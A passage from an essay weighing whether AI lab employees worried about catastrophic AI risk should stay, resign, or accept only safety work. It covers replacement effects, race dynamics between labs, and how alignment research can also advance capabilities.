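Critics of refusal worry most about who would replace the researchers who leave. One reader of the call to resign thought it more likely than not that AI would kill everyone, but still advised lab employees to stay. The reader argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capability research and care far less about the danger, and that it would be better for worried people to be inside when many of them could press for a pause together. In the discussion with the OpenAI researcher, another participant guessed that if only some of the worried people left, AI development would slow by 1% and the field's awareness of the risks would fall by 10%.

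Those two numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the argument depends on. The argument is strongest for people who can act on their concern, such as a manager who decides whether a model is ready for release. A worried engineer whose job is to make training more efficient may do no more for safety than an unworried one. She may also stop worrying. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues can change a person's views for reasons she wouldn't endorse, and that pay can keep people in a job after they think they should leave. Employees may also never act together unless somebody organises them. The charity now tells lab employees that their influence "may disappear soon".

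A related argument is that people hired to make AI safer can study the most powerful models inside a lab, with more computing power and better information than outsiders have. Their work may also spread to competitors. 80,000 Hours believes that Anthropic's 2023 policy on when to hold back dangerous models influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted similar policies within about a year. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives one person's reasons for leaving a foundation for the lab. The author thought the move might be the best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, but wasn't confident.

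Raemon replied that people had already tried this at OpenAI. Two groups of safety researchers had left, and several members of the second said they had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI then dissolved the team to which it had promised the computing power. Safety researchers also now have more alternatives to the labs, including government institutes and non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities. But outsiders can test only what a lab lets them see. If every safety researcher left, the labs would still build the models, with nobody inside to notice when one misbehaved. This is the best argument for staying, but it applies to only a small share of the labs' jobs.

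The last argument is that if careful people leave the most careful lab, a less careful one may reach superintelligence first, and that if Americans stop, China may get there first. If the less trusted labs are only two to five months behind, as estimated, this argument deserves to be taken seriously, because the leaders would lose their lead if they alone paused for six months.

Every lab can use concern about its rivals to justify going faster, and Coxon thought Anthropic was doing so. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. This concern is also hard to reconcile with the argument that a researcher who leaves will simply be replaced. A researcher who is easy to replace does not slow her lab by leaving, so her departure does not help its rivals. If her departure does help them, she was hard to replace, and refusals by people like her at every lab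 could slow the whole race. The concern about rivals is therefore a much stronger reason for researchers to act jointly across labs than for one engineer to stay in her job.

### Accepting only safety work

Refusing capability work while accepting safety work seems to offer both advantages, because the lab loses labour for the work that adds to the danger but keeps the people who might reduce it. 80,000 Hours recommends roughly this, and the conditional pledge would allow it, since signers could spend the K months on safety projects.

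Much of the work at AI labs contributes to both alignment and capabilities. RLHF began as a way to make models follow people's wishes, but it also made them far more useful, which brought in customers and money and arguably sped up the field. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* extends the point to work that sounds purely protective. Engineers can use a test of dangerous abilities as a target for improving their product, and research into the inner workings of a neural network may show them how to build a more efficient one. In the discussion of the OpenAI researcher's pledge, one participant concluded that anyone who avoids contributing to capabilities must also avoid contributing to alignment.

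Rejecting all safety jobs at AI labs goes too far, because the jobs differ a great deal. Protecting models from theft and writing the rules for when to delay a release do little to make models more powerful. Training a model to do what customers want is the hardest case, since the company would pay for that work even if nobody worried about catastrophe. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says that people in the field disagree about which research does.

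A job's safety label is not much help to applicants, because a lab can call almost anything alignment. Raemon asked Barnes what evidence would persuade him that a safety job was not real. Barnes said he would reconsider if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if the company rewrote the team's goals to put less weight on safety. An applicant could apply the same tests before accepting an offer, and ask what happened the last time the team wanted to delay a model.

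Even respected researchers who do real safety work can help a lab recruit the capability researchers a boycott is meant to keep away, because their presence makes the company look more responsible. A safety researcher could limit this effect by saying publicly which work she refuses to do and why, if her employer lets her.
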